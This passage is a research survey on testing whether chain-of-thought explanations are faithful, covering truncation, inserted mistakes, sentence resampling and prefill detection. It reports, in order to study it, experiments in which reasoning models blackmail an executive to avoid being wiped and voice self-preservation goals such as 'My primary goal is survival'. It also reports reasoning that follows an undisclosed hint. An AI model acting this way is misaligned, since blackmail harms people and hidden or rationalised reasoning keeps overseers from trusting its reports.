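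Running the new sequence in the real environment can only lead to reachable states. If a simulator stands in for a patient, this guarantee holds only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The explanation also differs from a counterfactual state in that it shows what the agent should have done to get a better result, rather than what would have made the agent decide differently.

### Good scores without a faithful explanation

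An explanation can use a reachable state and help people predict the agent without being faithful, as the example of two sensors on one door shows. The agent goes right when the door is open, which is state (1,1), and left when it is closed, which is (0,0). Suppose the network follows sensor 1 and ignores sensor 2. The only counterfactual state that the environment can produce for going left is (0,0), where both readings change. This state is realistic, the agent reaches it, and anyone who has seen it can predict the agent perfectly. But an agent that follows sensor 2 has the same counterfactual state. State (0,1) would distinguish the two agents and is a smaller change from (1,1), but the environment can't produce it.

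Generators that learn from recorded play are likely to have this problem too. If two objects always move together in the recordings, realistic pictures will change both, and people may think the agent responds to an object that it ignores.

The studies with people each measure something real, but a method could do well on any of them with an unfaithful explanation. Realism ratings depend only on the picture, so a genuine frame labelled with the wrong action would still be rated fully realistic. People can predict actions partly from knowing the game, and they can name the right strategy by guessing the reward. Trust is even less informative, because people can trust an explanation that is wrong.

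A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. Frost and colleagues showed people accurate recordings of the agent's behaviour, and they still did no better than chance at recognising it.

The hidden-ship experiment in Space Invaders comes closest to testing faithfulness, because the researchers built the flaw themselves and knew the right answer. But it covers only one flaw in one game, and addresses only what the agent can't see. A stronger test would use many agents with different hidden inputs, check every picture's label against the agent, and include a group that sees plausible explanations generated for the wrong agent. If that group did equally well, something other than the explanations would be helping people.

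## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: edited and resampled reasoning

A game-playing agent outputs only actions, so researchers have to construct the explanation themselves. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and this text already looks like an explanation. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the text by editing it and checking whether the answer changes. But the edited text may be something the model would never have written, just as an altered game frame may be one the game could never produce.

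### Text as the state

A language model is a policy that writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is all the text so far, including the user's request, the action is the next token, and the transition function appends that token to the text. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model write many answers, reward the good ones and adjust the network to make the tokens in them more likely. *Thinking Seeds* (2026), a paper on such training, likewise treats unfinished reasoning as a state, which the policy may reach by itself or start from when someone else supplies it.

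If a researcher edits a model's chain of thought by hand, the result is off-policy but still reachable, because any string of tokens could come from some policy. Editing the environment's output, however, can create an unreachable state. For example, suppose a model uses a calculator to add 2 + 2 and a researcher changes the result to 5. The edited text is unreachable because no policy could make a working calculator return 5 for that sum.

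The threshold that Witty and colleagues used to define on-policy states doesn't work for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, so any practical threshold would make even the model's own writing off-policy. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) instead calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text given the text before it.

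### Inserting mistakes and cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used two tests that researchers still rely on. One cuts off the chain of thought after each sentence in turn and has the model answer from what is left. If the answer matches the one the model gives after the full reasoning, the removed sentences may be post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them after the conclusion was settled. Lanham and colleagues caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful.

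*LIFT* (2025) expresses this test as a number. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the truncation faithfulness of step i is

log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

If removing step i and everything after it lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. The paper's claim that truncation avoids the unnatural text that other edits introduce is only partly true. The model would normally have kept reasoning at that point, so a forced early answer is also off-policy.

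The other test inserts a mistake into the reasoning and lets the model write the rest. The answer may stay the same even if it depends on the reasoning, because the model can correct the mistake in the text that follows. If it corrects 75% of inserted mistakes, a mistake that would otherwise always change the answer will do so only 25% of the time. Researchers still corrupt individual steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, combines this with measurements of the model's internal states.

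### How to resample a sentence

Macar and colleagues replace a sentence with others that the model itself writes in the same place. They measure the effect of sentence Sᵢ as follows:

1. Keep the text before Sᵢ and delete the rest.
2. Have the model write 100 new continuations, each ending in a final response.
3. Select the continuations whose first sentence, Tᵢ, differs in meaning from Sᵢ. A separate network scores how similar the two are, and a score below the median counts as different.
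4. Compare the outcomes with those that occur when Sᵢ stays in place.

The importance of Sᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outcomes:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the outcome with Sᵢ in place and A′ is the outcome after resampling. For example, if blackmail occurs 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, the importance is 0.22. The number is never negative, so it doesn't reveal whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

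A model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the researchers find the closest match to Sᵢ in the new text, resample from there, and repeat until no close match appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same formula but includes only continuations in which the idea never returns.

### The blackmail experiments

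Macar and colleagues took their main scenario from earlier research by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. A model handles a company's email, which shows that the company will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and one listed only as "qwen-32b". Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

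The paper doesn't describe how developers trained these models. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly trained by reinforcement learning, because the paper that introduced it describes that training. The results for the other three are evidence about language models as policies, but not necessarily about policies produced by reinforcement learning.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, including DeepSeek-R1. Their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that such sentences rationalise the decision to blackmail rather than cause it, but don't consider this definitive.

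Deleting a sentence about survival from the reasoning doesn't remove the threat to the model, because the emails announcing the wipe are still in the prompt. The result therefore shows that stating the goal made little difference, but not that the model would have blackmailed anyone without the planned wipe. Testing that would require changing the emails.

Sentences that plan the blackmail had higher counterfactual++ importance, probably in part because the measure keeps only continuations that never mention a similar plan. A model that never plans blackmail is unlikely to commit it, and whatever led the model away from blackmail could also have removed the planning sentences. The simpler measure doesn't have this problem, because it selects only on the replacement sentence and not on later text, but it gave similar scores to every category.

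### Hand edits and resampled text compared

Macar and colleagues then inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, they sampled many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They did this at the five most important positions in each chain and repeated it in a whistleblowing scenario.

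The first three kinds of edit barely changed how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. Randomly chosen positions gave similar results.

The immediate effects differed less. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence in the text right after it, and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The last column comes from a separate test on mathematics problems.

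| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect, new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect, new plan | Mathematics: no effect, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5%, 64.7% | 14.0%, 78.5% | 9.2%, 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1%, 64.2% | 25.7%, 70.5% | 24.2%, 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6%, 62.0% | 17.8%, 77.8% | 22.5%, 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4%, 67.4% | 7.1%, 87.4% | 32.3%, 55.1% |

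In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only about three percentage points more often than handwritten ones. This small gap can explain the large difference in final outcomes only if the later text also matters, for example because the model returns to its old plan more often after a handwritten sentence. A new plan also isn't always better. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning shifted from the executive's passcode to how to exploit his affair.

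In mathematics, the pattern partly reversed. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect about a third of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The advantage of resampled text in these two scenarios may therefore not hold for every task.

Resampled sentences must work better because of their wording or position, since the source of a sentence can't make a difference by itself. A model's next token depends only on the text so far. If someone typed a resampled sentence by hand in the same place, the state would be identical, and so would the distribution of continuations, apart from small numerical errors.

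Both explanations are plausible. One model had speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", and the model moved on to another idea. "But I'm not sure", copied from a different run, could refer to anything. Perhaps a sentence carefully written to address the current plan would have as much effect as a resampled one. Macar and colleagues had an agent write sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these also had less effect than resampled ones. So a likely sentence isn't necessarily as effective as a resampled one, but the experiment doesn't show whether a more specific sentence would be.

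Resampling also works only where the model sometimes writes a sentence with the intended meaning. If the model is already close to changing its answer in those places, the comparison favours resampling.

### Do models reject text that isn't theirs?

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of hand edits to error correction. They say the model ignores or overwrites an edit because the text is unfamiliar, as though it had classified the text as "not me" or "not relevant". Several studies from 2026 support the error-correction explanation, but there is weaker evidence that the model treats the text as "not me".

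von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open-weight models. The edits included false facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. All the problems were ones that every model could solve, and most models still usually reached the right answer. After most edits, expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common than their usual 15.3% of sentences, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

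Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the models' reasoning by 53% to 665% on average, depending on the model. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to recover, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning is irrelevant.

Paraphrasing had the most consistent harmful effect, even though it was meant to preserve the content. In the text that followed, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to 7.6%, and for most models the reasoning became much shorter. An edit can therefore change the answer through its style, so a changed answer in the mistake test doesn't prove that the model used the particular fact the researcher altered.

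Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell that someone else wrote part of their output. They inserted text about harmless preferences, such as whether independent or blockbuster games are better, and asked the models whether the text was their own. When the text opposed its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged untouched text. With a more helpful prompt, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But models almost never mentioned the alteration when they were simply continuing other altered conversations.

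Models often returned to their usual preference without recognising that the inserted text was not their own. Detecting the text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text argued against the model's usual preference than when it argued for it. Resistance therefore seems to be better explained by disagreement with the content than by recognising another author. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, also found that models had only a very modest ability to detect changes to their own reasoning, and were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning.

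Detection can also depend on artifacts of the experimental setup. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the software that reloaded old conversations added hidden formatting tags. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the text was foreign, and removing them changed the results. Similarly, a saliency method that covers part of an image with a grey patch can end up measuring the network's response to the patch's edge.

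Foreign text can still have a large effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They moved the first part of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The model was a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 that had learned by imitating R1's outputs, so it is closer to a surrogate policy than to a model trained directly by reinforcement learning.

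An unreviewed partial replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the same reasoning to two smaller models. With the full chain, the rate of hinted answers rose from 28.7% to 92.5% in a smaller distillation of R1, and from 30.6% to 77.1% in Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained differently. A full chain usually makes its conclusion obvious, so the final figures overstate the influence of any one step. The replication also found duplicates in the original data, leaving 38 distinct questions.

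Short off-policy edits can also have large effects if they contain information that the policy needs. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot policy that writes reasoning before it moves. Swapping an object in the reasoning lowered its success rate by 20.8 percentage points even though the instruction was still correct. When the instruction was wrong, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success. An edit that changes behaviour is useful evidence that the policy depends on the text.

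### What resampling can't reach

Resampling keeps the text typical of the model, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations per sentence, 20 chains of 50 sentences each would take 100,000 continuations for one model, not counting any repeated rounds to measure resilience. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

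A study of how Qwen3-8B screens résumés reduced the number of samples by resampling only once from each sentence. It used 500 reasoning chains for each version of a résumé and grouped similar sentences. In one case, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. This design works for sentences that recur in many chains, but it can't measure the effect of an unusual sentence in one chain.

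The alternative sentence a researcher wants may also never appear in the samples. If the model writes a suitable sentence once in 1,000 attempts, 100 samples will contain none about 90% of the time. Macar and colleagues also sampled each token only from the most likely ones, which together had a probability of 95%, so some sentences could never appear. Resampling is therefore least useful when a model almost always takes the same course of action, which may be when people most want to know what would make it act differently.

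Another problem is that replacing a sentence usually changes more than the idea being tested. Suppose a model always writes "this breaks the rules" together with "someone might find out". Resampling will produce both or neither, so it can't show which concern affects the decision. Conditional attribution has the same limitation. Separating the two concerns requires off-policy text, much as researchers sometimes need unreachable game states.

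Even restarting a model from its own text isn't exact, because researchers normally submit the text as a new prompt, which can produce slightly different values inside the network from those in the original run. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) compared this method with restoring the saved internal state, using each to find tokens that decide whether an answer is correct. The tokens selected by both methods made up 34% to 90% of those selected by either. For two exact restorations, the overlap was 63% to 96%. The choice of method had little effect on averages, so conclusions about whole categories of sentences are safer than claims that one token was decisive.

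Newer methods avoid some of these problems by no longer requiring text that the model would typically write. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that resampling takes a lot of compute and doesn't show which earlier sentence influenced which later one. Its method, AttriCoT, fits a causal model to the results of interventions and attributes each part of the reasoning to earlier parts.

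*When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) keeps the reasoning text unchanged but replaces the network's internal activity during the reasoning with activity from a run without reasoning. In its pilot experiments, answers often depended only weakly on the reasoning, especially in question answering. But there may be no text that produces this mixture of internal states, so a surprising result could again occur because the later parts of the network received unfamiliar input.
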